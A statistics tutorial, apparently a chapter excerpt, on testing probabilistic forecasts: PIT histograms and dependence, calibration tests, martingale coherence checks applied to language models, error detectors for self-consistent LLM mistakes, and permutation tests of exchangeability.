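Under independence, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. Wu and Griffin use four lags, so the 5% threshold is 9.5.

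### A daily forecast that ignores yesterday

Suppose a quantity has a standard normal distribution in the long run, but each day's value has a correlation of 0.8 with the day before:

$$y_t=0.8\,y_{t-1}+0.6\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal variables. A model ignores yesterday's value and forecasts a standard normal distribution every day. Each PIT value is uniform, so the histogram is flat in expectation. But neighbouring PIT values have a correlation of

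$$\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac{0.8}{2}\approx0.79,$$

and the 95% band for 100 forecasts is about ±0.20. At lags of two, three and four days the correlations are 0.62, 0.49 and 0.39. A sample with exactly these four correlations would have $Q\approx146$.

The dependence matters to anyone who uses the forecasts. After a day with a value of 2, the model gives a probability of about 2% that the next day's value will be above 2, but the true probability is 25%.

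The histogram for any particular 100 days may be far from flat, because the PIT values change slowly and can stay high or low for weeks. The share of values below 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for independent values. In more than a quarter of such samples, that share alone is far enough from 50% to trigger the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, although the test's nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. Diebold and colleagues point out that such tests are joint tests of uniformity and independence, so a rejection does not show which of the two failed. They recommend examining the histogram and the correlations separately. If the correlations are large, the tester should not treat a small Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value as evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

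They illustrate this with 8,000 simulated financial returns, in which calm and volatile periods alternate and extreme values are common. They evaluated four ways of forecasting the last 4,000:

| Forecast | Histogram of PIT values | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every time | Peaks at both ends | Strong in squares and fourth powers |
| Distribution of the first 4,000 returns | Almost perfect | Strong in squares and fourth powers |
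| Changing volatility, normal distribution | Slight peaks at the ends, hump in the middle | No sign of ignored volatility |
| Changing volatility, correct distribution | Good | Good |

The correlations in the top two rows appear after the tester subtracts the mean from the PIT values and raises the differences to the second or fourth power. A volatile day makes another extreme return more likely, but in either direction, so the PIT values themselves are nearly uncorrelated. A Ljung–Box test on the PIT values alone could easily miss the dependence.

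Correct forecasts can also have dependent PIT values if they look several steps ahead. When a model forecasts demand two days ahead every day, consecutive forecasts overlap, and one surprise affects both. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PIT values into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups, because the values within each group should be independent. A forecast seven days ahead needs seven groups, and testing each at a level of 0.05/7, about 0.7%, keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that forecasts made on the same date may also violate the assumptions of the Anderson–Darling test. For example, one heatwave can push demand above the forecast in twenty cities at once.

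With binary outcomes, the randomisation weakens the test of independence. If the model always predicts the same probability $p$, and $p$ is correct, the correlation between randomised PIT values is $3p(1-p)$ times the correlation between the outcomes. The twenty outcomes with 7 errors have a lag-one correlation of 0.61, which is outside the 95% band of ±0.44. If the model's predicted error probability is 0.35, randomising lowers the correlation to about 0.42 on average, just inside the band. At an error rate of 5%, randomising would remove about 86% of the correlation. A tester who suspects that rare errors cluster should instead subtract the predicted probabilities from the outcomes and compute the correlations of the differences.

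### When the forecast distribution is an estimate

Many models give only a point prediction. A team can still approximate PIT values by ranking each new error among a sample of old ones, but the usual thresholds may then be wrong. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, studied this procedure because the European Central Bank recommends PIT-based checks for banks' internal risk models.

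If a team ranks $m$ new errors against the same $n$ old ones, any peculiarity of the old sample affects all $m$ PIT values. For instance, if the old sample contains unusually few large errors, too many of the new ones will look extreme. The random variation in $\hat F_n(u)$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/m}$. With 252 cases in each sample, about a year of trading days, a nominal 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a false alarm roughly 30% of the time. Lis found that the statistic behaves almost exactly like the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so the team can use the two-sample test's thresholds instead.

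A rolling reference sample causes different problems. Lis ranked each observation among the previous 252 and then added it to the reference sample for later ones, which makes successive PIT values dependent and their histogram flatter than would be expected by chance. When the number of tested cases approached 252, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values had almost no correlation with those from the exact distribution. A rolling sample can also hide a slow drift, as comparing each week with the previous one does.

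### Uniform values for Bayesian models

Testing a Bayesian model on the same outcomes used to fit its posterior uses the data twice. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) shows that the resulting PIT values are uniform only in the limit of large samples. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, solve this problem without holding out any data. In their method, the tester draws one value of the parameters from the posterior, treats it as the true value, and computes the PIT values from it.

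This works because, if the model and prior are right, the true parameters are a draw from the prior and the data are generated from them. Given the data, a draw from the posterior then has, by definition, the same distribution as the true parameters, so PIT values computed from it are exactly independent and uniform. The result depends partly on which value the tester drew, so Covington and Miller repeat the test for many draws and combine the p-values with a formula that allows for their dependence. In their experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal rate for levels up to 5%.

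Compared with a posterior predictive check, testing PIT values gives a known false-alarm rate and a standard set of tests. The tester can use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the PIT values are uniform, and Hoeffding's test to check whether neighbouring values are dependent, including nonlinearly. She can also test whether the values depend on an input that the model ignores or on their position in the sequence. Covington and Miller simulated series of 500 observations in which the noise grew steadily, but the model assumed constant noise. The test for dependence on position detected the change, while the other tests found no serious problem.

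They also simulated 100 binary outcomes, each of which copied the one before it with probability 0.8 and was otherwise a new coin toss. The model assumed independent outcomes with a constant unknown probability. The test of uniformity gave a p-value of 0.74, and the test on neighbouring values gave about 0.000005, so the default tests detected the dependence without anyone having to choose the number of switches as a test statistic. With a badly chosen prior, under which only about 2% of outcomes were expected to be ones, the p-value for uniformity also fell, to 0.0002. A rejection by one test therefore does not always identify which part of the model is wrong.

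### Reliability diagrams and calibration tests for classifiers

For a classifier, a reliability diagram is usually easier to interpret than a PIT histogram. The tester groups cases with similar predicted probabilities and plots the share of positive outcomes in each group against the average prediction. If the probabilities are right, the points lie close to the diagonal. In the flu clinic example, the point for flagged patients lies on the diagonal in summer but 47 percentage points above it in January.

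The reliability diagram can also reveal errors that largely cancel in the PIT histogram. Suppose a model gives 100 loan applicants a 10% probability of default and another 100 a 30% probability, but the true rate is 20% in both groups. The cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values then differs from uniform by at most 0.03, and with 200 cases the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 0.10 to reject uniformity. The reliability diagram shows one point 10 percentage points above the diagonal and another 10 below it.

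A common calibration test compares the number of positives $O_b$ in each group $b$ with the sum $E_b$ of the predicted probabilities:

$$X^2=\sum_b\frac{(O_b-E_b)^2}{V_b},\qquad V_b=\sum_{i\in b}p_i(1-p_i).$$

If the tester did not use these cases to fit the model, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. With 20 defaults in each group of loans, $X^2$ is $100/9+100/21\approx15.9$, which gives a p-value of 0.0004.

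Many developers instead report the expected calibration error, which is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. It is 10 percentage points for the loans, but even a perfect model would have an error above zero. With 200 cases in ten equal groups and predictions near 50%, chance alone produces an error of about 9 points.

The formula for $V_b$ adds the variances of individual cases, which is correct only if their outcomes are independent given the predictions. Duplicates therefore distort the p-value, just as they distort the error bars on a measured accuracy. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of cancellation for each of 1,000 records, and 130 are cancellations. The reliability diagram is the same whether or not the records are independent, but the p-value is 0.002 if they are and 0.32 if they come from 100 customers with ten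 records each, whose outcomes are always the same for a given customer.

Simulating labels independently from the predicted probabilities gives the same misleading p-value, because the simulation also assumes independence. Resampling whole customers instead of single records accounts for the dependence, if each record in the log is linked to a customer.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

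A model can pass a calibration test while ignoring useful information, because the test only checks whether the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. If the loan model had given all 200 applicants a 20% probability of default, its probabilities would have been calibrated, but they could not have helped anyone decide which loans to approve.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrate the problem with four imaginary weather forecasters. The true distribution each day is normal with variance 1, and its mean $\mu_t$ varies independently from day to day. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$. The climatological forecaster always forecasts the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. Over 10,000 forecasts, both have flat PIT histograms and independent PIT values, but the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider.

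The other two forecasters make mistakes that cancel out. The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Every forecast is wrong, but the PIT values are uniform. A tester can find the error by comparing the PIT values with the forecasts, because the values average 0.37 after an upward shift and 0.63 after a downward one. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that if the forecasts are correct, the PIT values are independent of the forecasts as well as of one another, so a tester can also check for independence from the forecasts.

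Gneiting and colleagues took the last forecaster from Hamill. Its forecasts are too high a third of the time, too low a third of the time, and too wide the remaining third. The distribution of its PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. In the simulation these errors occur in random order. If a deployed model made the same kind of error for long stretches, neighbouring PIT values would have a correlation of about 0.15, which could usually be detected from a few hundred forecasts.

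Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest distributions. A proper scoring rule measures both calibration and narrowness, since it gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. By this score, the ideal forecaster beats the climatological one by an average of 0.35 per forecast. If a shift makes some inputs useless but the team regularly recalibrates its model, the PIT values may stay uniform while the score falls.

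Taylor's *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* considers forecasts designed specifically to pass calibration tests based on PIT values. A team that selects models by these tests alone may therefore end up with one that passes but predicts badly.

All of these tests need observed outcomes, which can take years to arrive for a loan. Wilkinson and Ferro's test compares successive forecasts of the same event and needs hardly any observed outcomes.

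## Checks of whether a model is consistent with itself

A coherence check tests whether a model's predictions agree with one another when they should, so a team can run it before outcomes are known. Suppose a clinic puts the records of 50 patients in a language model's prompt and asks for the probability that the next patient has flu. If the order of the records carries no information, shuffling them should not change the answer. The answer should also stay the same, on average, if the clinic first has the model generate a few more patient records and adds them to the prompt. If the clinic asks the same factual question fifteen times, it should get the same answer each time.

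These checks find contradictions among a model's predictions. A model can pass all of them and still predict badly, because wrong predictions can be consistent with each other.

### The martingale property

The check with invented patients tests the martingale property, which the coin of unknown bias satisfied for one extra toss. For any number of extra cases, the property requires a model that has seen the first $n$ cases to make the same prediction for the next case as for any later one:

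$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

Many models predict only the next case. To find the right-hand side for such a model, the tester lets it generate the $k-1$ cases in between, records its prediction for case $n+k$, and averages over many repetitions. The generated cases come from the model, so they contain no new information about the world. (The generative predictive p-value also uses generated examples, but it compares them with real held-out ones, so it is not a coherence check.)

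Laplace's rule is the simplest predictor with this property. After $s$ ones in $n$ outcomes, it gives a one the probability $p=(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is the prediction of a Bayesian with a uniform prior on a coin's bias. With probability $p$ the rule generates a one and its next prediction is $(s+2)/(n+3)$. Otherwise it generates a zero and its next prediction is $(s+1)/(n+3)$. The average of the two is

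$$p\,\frac{s+2}{n+3}+(1-p)\,\frac{s+1}{n+3}=\frac{s+1+p}{n+3}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}=p.$$

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the equation holds for all $k$.

A predictor can pass the martingale check but fail the reordering check. Suppose a rule starts at 0.5 and, after each outcome, moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards that outcome. The expected movement is zero under the rule's own predictions, so it has the martingale property. But it predicts 0.505 after a zero and then a one, and 0.495 after a one and then a zero.

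The reverse is also possible. Suppose a rule squares the odds that Laplace's rule gives. It ignores the order of the outcomes because it uses only their counts. After a single 1, it predicts another 1 with probability 0.8. If it then generates a 1, that probability rises to 0.9, and if it generates a 0, the probability falls to 0.5. The average, weighted by how likely the rule is to generate each outcome, is 0.82, so the rule becomes more confident on average from data it generated itself.

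For binary outcomes, a prediction rule treats the outcomes as exchangeable if it passes both the martingale check and the order check exactly after every possible history. The martingale property makes the next two outcomes as likely to be "one then zero" as "zero then one", and insensitivity to order makes all later predictions the same after either sequence.

### Two diagnostics for language models

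Falck and colleagues motivate their tests with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50, so the company can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can change on average merely because it generated other patients' results first. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

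Their method generates $J$ continuations of the observed data, each with $m$ new values, and computes two statistics. Let $w_{j,i}$ be the $i$-th new value in continuation $j$. The first compares the first half of each continuation with the second half:

$$T_{1,g}=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j}\Big[\sum_{i\le m/2}g(w_{j,i})-\sum_{i>m/2}g(w_{j,i})\Big].$$

For coin tosses $g(w)=w$, so $T_{1,g}$ is the share of ones in the first halves minus the share in the second halves. For continuous data they also use $g(w)=w^2$, which reacts to changes in spread. The second statistic is

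$$T_{2,k}=\sum_{j,\,i}\frac{w_{j,i}\,(w_{j,i+1}-w_{j,i+k})}{Jm},$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to $m-k-1$. For coin tosses, it compares how often a one follows a one immediately with how often a one follows it $k$ places later. Under the martingale property both statistics have an expected value of zero.

To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues computed the same statistics on 300 sets of continuations from a reference Bayesian model. For coin tosses, they used Laplace's rule. Suppose the context has 15 ones in 50 tosses and the tester generates 200 continuations of 100 tosses each. The reference values of $T_{1,g}$ lie within about ±0.013 in 95% of repetitions. If a language model produced 30% ones in the first halves of its continuations and 36% in the second halves, its value of −0.06 would be far outside that range.

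The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt stated that the data were i.i.d. and gave the type of distribution but not its parameter. In the main tests, the observed data were shuffled before each continuation was generated, so their original order could not affect the result.

With 50 observed coin tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the reference interval. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside the interval for coins with a 30% or 50% chance of a one. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. In a further test, the two open models generated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, and the share of ones kept drifting upwards. Small errors at each step could explain why violations are more frequent in longer continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each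 step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The models did worse on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1. When the true mean was −1 and the models generated 50 values after 100 real ones, all except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5's values had too low a variance, 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must predict with a variance above 1, because she is also uncertain about the mean. When the true mean was 0, the models often appeared to satisfy the martingale property over short continuations.

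A third experiment used invented patient records written in words, in which a fever raised the probability of disease from 30% to 70%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty falls at the right rate as the amount of data grows. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when there were few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian model.

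GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. The larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which is otherwise similar, so Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may make predictions less Bayesian. They also trained the smallest GPT-3 further on 10,000 coin-toss sequences, which improved its results, but it still didn't pass every check.

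### Making newer models more coherent

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate randomness in the data from uncertainty that more examples would remove, using Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, two model families from 2024. This separation requires an exchangeable Bayesian predictor. They state that prompting a language model does not by itself provide one, so they correct the predictions in two ways.

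Jayasekera and colleagues' first correction is to average the model's predictions over many random orders of the examples in the prompt. Their second is to filter the extra inputs that their method adds to the prompt along with model-generated answers. They discard any input that changes the average prediction by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that passing this filter is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian behaviour.

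On artificial data, the corrected predictions behaved much as they should. The removable part of the uncertainty fell as the number of examples grew, and was largest far from the examples. It was less consistent at detecting questions from a different dataset, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question from the other dataset gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen one from the original dataset. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 across six pairings of three question sets, and was below 0.5 in three of the six pairings. Making the model more coherent therefore did not make it reliable at detecting shifted inputs.

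Averaging predictions over orders makes a model pass the reordering check almost by construction, but the model can then no longer use the order even when it is informative. For example, if the examples in the prompt alternate between two answers, a language model that sees them in order may use the pattern to predict the next answer correctly, but shuffling destroys the pattern.

A failed check proves that the model is not an exchangeable Bayesian predictor for the data tested. In the experiments of Falck and colleagues, that was a fault because the prompt stated that the data were i.i.d. But a good model should fail the check on a deployment log with a weekly cycle, because it should give different predictions for Saturday and Sunday.

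### Laplace's rule on an alternating sequence

Feed Laplace's rule the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a one | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is exactly 1/2 before every zero and slightly lower before every one, approaching 1/2 as the sequence grows. Someone who always bet on the more probable outcome would lose whenever a one came up and have to guess at random whenever a zero did, so they would be wrong three-quarters of the time. If they instead always bet on the opposite of the last outcome, they would never be wrong after the first case.

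The rule nevertheless passes every coherence check. Its predictions depend only on the counts, so reordering the observations does not change them. It has the martingale property exactly, as calculated above. It gives the same probability each time a tester repeats the same query. It is the reference model in the coin-toss test of Falck and colleagues, so its samples would fall inside the 95% interval in about 95% of tests.

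The tester misses the alternation because it compares the rule only with samples from the rule. After 50 alternating outcomes, the rule generates sequences that look like tosses of a nearly fair coin, and these agree with its predictions, but the real sequence keeps alternating. A predictive check on the next 50 outcomes would show about 24 switches in an average replicate and 49 in the real data, and fewer than one replicate in a hundred trillion would switch every time. A histogram of randomised PIT values would look flat, but neighbouring values would have a correlation of about −0.75.

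Even the martingale property can reveal the error if it is checked on real outcomes instead of generated ones. Laplace's rule gives a one the same probability in case 1,000 as in the next case. As the alternating outcomes arrive, its forecast for case 1,000 changes by −1/6, +1/6, −1/10, +1/10, and so on, so every second revision cancels the one before it. If the rule were right about the data, the expected value of the next revision would be zero whatever the earlier revisions had been.

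### Revisions of a forecast

Some systems forecast the same event repeatedly, as when a grid operator forecasts Saturday's electricity demand every day from Monday to Friday. Since all five forecasts concern the same quantity, the average of Tuesday's possible forecasts should equal Monday's forecast. This version of the martingale property does not require the days to be exchangeable.

Wilkinson and Ferro turn it into a test. If $F_i$ is the forecast on day $i$, the tester draws a random value $x_{i+1}$ from the next day's forecast $F_{i+1}$ and computes its position in the current one,

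$$u_i=F_i(x_{i+1}).$$

For the last forecast, she uses the actual outcome instead of a random draw. If the forecasts are calibrated and each one uses all the information in the earlier ones, the values $u_i$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose Monday's forecast is a normal distribution with mean 500 megawatts and standard deviation 50, and Tuesday's has mean 530 and standard deviation 40. If the tester draws 570 from Tuesday's forecast, the value for Monday is 0.92. She can't conclude anything from a single value, but with values from many weeks she can apply the same tests as for ordinary PIT values.

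The test can find faults before any outcome arrives. In one of their examples, a forecaster avoids large changes by moving only halfway from the previous forecast to the best available one. Earlier revisions then help predict the next one, and the values are not uniform.

In another example, the outcome is a sum of independent shocks, and the forecaster believes their standard deviation is twice its true value. The mean of each forecast is correct, so a traditional check on revisions of the mean finds nothing. But the forecasts move less than their stated uncertainty implies, so the values $u_i$ cluster around 0.5. The effect is strongest near the end. After conversion to a normal scale, the values should have a variance of 1. Their variance is 0.63 with two shocks still to come but 0.93 with eleven to come, so the error is much harder to detect early on.

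The tester should also compare forecasts that are further apart, because comparing only neighbours can miss an inconsistency. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which the values for each neighbouring pair are uniform and independent, but the value for the first and third is not uniform.

If the forecasts fail this test with the final outcome left out, they are not calibrated for any observation. Passing is much weaker evidence. Wilkinson and Ferro consider testing a calibrated sequence of forecasts against an unrelated observation. Only the last value uses the observation, so the earlier values would still be independent and uniform, and the test would probably not reject.

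This could happen in deployment if a configuration error connected the grid operator's model to data from another city. The model might revise its forecasts perfectly from Monday to Friday, but for the wrong city's demand. With five forecasts a week, four of the five values would look normal, so the operator would do better to collect the final values from many weeks and test them separately.

### Repeated answers to one question

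Many methods for detecting errors in language models ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that such methods miss. When a model's top answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer, and inconsistent if any of them differs in meaning.

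Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as model size increased, so these errors made up a growing share of the total.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. A second method uses the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, and a third asks the model whether its answer is true. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. AUROC here is the probability that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher error score than a correct one:

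| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether it is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same type of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it was close to chance on self-consistent ones. This follows largely from its definition, because a set of identical answers has zero entropy. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the model sometimes varies its correct answers, which then receive higher entropy than the errors it repeats.

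The two best detectors use information from outside the model's answers. Both need labelled examples, and one also needs a second model. A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in training data, and two models trained on similar text could share those misconceptions.

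### Using coherence without labels

Coherence checks have the practical advantage of needing no labels. A bank that must wait years to learn whether its borrowers default can run them today and repeat them whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The team has something definite to investigate if a check fails, but it can't infer the model's error rate from a pass, because unlabelled data alone aren't enough to determine accuracy.

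Developers can also train a model to be more coherent. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural networks that approximate Bayesian posteriors. Such a network trains on datasets simulated from a statistical model, then approximates the posterior for a new dataset almost immediately. The approximation can be very poor when the new data differ from the simulated data.

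Their method uses Bayes' rule, which implies that

$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}$$

has the same value for every $\theta$. For the sequence with 7 errors in 20 cases and a uniform prior, the numerator is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^{13}$. It is about 2.2 times as large at $\theta=0.3$ as at $\theta=0.5$, but so is the correct posterior density, and the ratio is 1/1,627,920 at both. If a network wrongly returned a flat posterior, the two ratios would differ.

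The self-consistency loss measures this disagreement. For a real dataset $x^*$ and the network's approximate posterior $q$, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log p(x^*\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log q(\theta\mid x^*)\big].$$

Mishra and colleagues prove that, when the likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is known, the loss is smallest only if $q$ is the exact posterior. The loss doesn't require true parameter values, so developers can compute it on real, unlabelled data and add it to the usual training on simulations.

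In a test with normally distributed data, an ordinary network trained on data centred near 0 already failed on data centred at 2. With the extra loss, the network remained accurate well beyond that, and as few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved the results. In a test on air passenger numbers from 15 European countries, the loss used data from eight of them. The resulting posteriors closely matched those of a slower standard method for all but one country.

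The loss corrects the network's calculations but doesn't change the statistical model, so if that model is wrong about the world, the network learns the wrong model's exact posterior. When the network also has to learn the likelihood, the loss alone doesn't guarantee even that. Mishra and colleagues point out that a network can minimise the loss by always returning the prior and treating all data as equally likely under every $\theta$, which makes its answers perfectly consistent with one another even though they ignore the data.

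A loss of zero also can't rule out dependence that the statistical model ignores. In the example with 7 errors, the likelihood uses only the number of errors, so a network with zero loss returns the same posterior whether the errors form two blocks or are evenly scattered.

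## Permutation tests: does the order of the data matter?

If a sequence is exchangeable, every ordering of its values was equally likely. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles the data many times and checks whether the observed order is unusual among the shuffled ones. Unlike a coherence check, this requires real data, but it doesn't require a model of how the data arose.

### From the definition to a p-value

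The tester chooses a statistic $T$, a number that depends on the order of the cases and is large when the order looks suspicious. She computes it for the observed order and for every possible reordering. The p-value is the share of orderings for which $T$ is at least as large as the observed value. Under exchangeability, all orderings are equally likely, so the p-value is 0.05 or less with a probability of at most 5%.

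Twenty distinct values already have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orderings, so in practice the tester draws $M$ random shuffles $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_M$ and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{m: T(z_{\sigma_m})\ge T(z)\}}{1+M}.$$

The added ones count the observed order itself. Under exchangeability, the observed sequence could just as well have been one of the shuffles, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $M+1$, ignoring ties. With 99 shuffles, $p\le0.05$ means the observed order ranks among the top five of 100, which happens 5% of the time. The test is valid for any number of cases, any number of shuffles and any distribution of the data. More shuffles make it more powerful.

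Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that statisticians in the 20th century often left out the ones added to the numerator and denominator because they regarded the formula as an estimate of the p-value over all orderings. Without them, the p-value can be zero. With 99 shuffles, an exchangeable sequence has a more extreme test statistic than every shuffle 1% of the time, so a tester who used the uncorrected formula with a threshold of 0.001 would have ten times the intended false-alarm rate.

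### The twenty outcomes, exactly

For the sequence with 7 errors and 13 correct predictions, no random shuffles are necessary. Exchanging two errors changes nothing, which leaves 77,520 distinct arrangements, and the tester can count those with 3 switches or fewer:

- With one switch there are two blocks, and either the errors or the correct predictions come first. That gives 2 arrangements.
- With two switches there are three blocks. Either the errors form the two outer blocks, which can happen in 6 ways, or the correct predictions do, in 12 ways. That gives 18.
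- With three switches there are two blocks of each kind. There are 6 ways to divide the errors, 12 ways to divide the correct predictions and 2 possible starting values, which gives 144.

The total is 164, so the p-value is 164/77,520, or 0.0021. An average arrangement has 9.1 switches.

This is lower than the predictive check's 0.029 because every shuffle has exactly seven errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an exchangeable sequence remains exchangeable after conditioning on any quantity that does not depend on the order, such as the number of errors. The tester can therefore hold that number fixed without affecting the false-alarm rate, and she doesn't need a prior or an estimate of the error rate.

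### Which statistic detects which violation

The test is valid for any statistic that the tester chooses in advance, but its power depends heavily on that choice. These are exact permutation p-values for the twenty outcomes:

| Statistic | Observed value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches | 3 | 0.0021 |
| Longest block of errors | 5 | 0.019 |
| Difference in errors between the first and last ten cases | 3 | 0.35 |
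| Total number of errors | 7 | 1 |

As in a predictive check, the number of switches is useful for detecting clusters, and the difference between halves is useful for detecting a lasting change. For continuous values, the tester can replace the number of switches with lag correlations, including the correlation at lag seven if she suspects a weekly cycle in daily data. A test that counts only low numbers of switches as extreme can detect clustered errors, which produce too few switches, but would miss a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, which produces too many.

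If a sensor becomes noisier but its average reading stays the same, a test based on the difference between the early and late averages has little power to detect the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the early and late values can detect it. If the tester does not know when the change happened, she can compute the difference at every possible split, scale each one for the sizes of the two parts, and use the largest. Searching over splits makes a large value more likely by chance, but the p-value remains valid because she repeats the search in every shuffle.

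The same method works for several statistics at once. A tester who computes the first three p-values in the table and reports only the smallest has to correct for having had three chances. She can multiply the smallest p-value by three, which gives 0.0063, or she can treat it as a single statistic and recompute the smallest of the three for every shuffle. The second correction usually loses less power when the statistics are related.

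### Nearest neighbours for images and text

Switches and averages don't work directly for images or documents. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) tests whether similar cases tend to be close together in the dataset's order. The test needs only a measure of similarity, such as the distance between embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images or texts.

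1. For each of the $N$ cases, find the $k$ most similar other cases, wherever they are in the sequence. The default is $k=10$.
2. For each pair of neighbours, record the index distance $|i-j|$, the number of positions between them.
3. Compare these distances with those of all possible pairs. The share of all pairs at a distance of at most $d$ is
$$B(d)=\sum_{d'=1}^{d}\frac{2(N-d')}{N(N-1)},$$
and the statistic is the largest gap, $T=\max_d|\hat F(d)-B(d)|$, where $\hat F(d)$ is the same share among neighbours.
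4. Shuffle the positions and recompute $T$. The neighbours stay the same, so the tester has to find them only once.

In a dataset of 1,000 cases, about 19% of all pairs are at most 100 positions apart. If 40% of the neighbour pairs are that close, $T$ is at least $0.40 - 0.19 = 0.21$. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov thresholds don't apply because pairs that share a case are not independent.

Cummings and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour test with the Ljung–Box test and a common drift detector based on principal components, using simulated two-dimensional data. In one scenario the averages drifted, in another the spread suddenly increased by half, and in the third each point depended on the previous three. Only the nearest-neighbour test reliably separated the original data from shuffled copies in all three. The Ljung–Box test did very well on the dependent points but poorly on the change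 in spread.

In one experiment with photographs, 250 consecutive pictures of aeroplanes sat in the middle of 2,500 otherwise random images, and the test gave a low p-value in almost all 50 runs. Each image's score, based on the distances to its neighbours, dipped where the aeroplanes were, so an analyst could have used the scores to locate them.

Cummings and colleagues used only 25 shuffles, so the standard formula can't give a p-value below 1/26, or about 0.038. They obtained smaller values by fitting a smooth curve to the shuffled statistics. The finite-sample guarantee does not cover these values, although the p-values for randomly ordered photographs looked uniform.

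The test also misses some obvious patterns. If images alternate between two cameras with different views, the neighbours of each image come from the same camera and are an even number of positions away. These distances have almost the same distribution as the distances between all pairs, so $T$ stays small.

### Inputs, residuals and losses

A tester can apply any of these statistics to a model's inputs, its residuals (outcomes minus predictions) or its losses, which measure how bad each prediction was. The results can differ. Temperatures follow the seasons, so a year of inputs to an electricity model will fail a test of exchangeability, but if the model handles temperature correctly, its residuals may show no pattern over time. Conversely, a fall in house prices may affect a price model's residuals but not its inputs.

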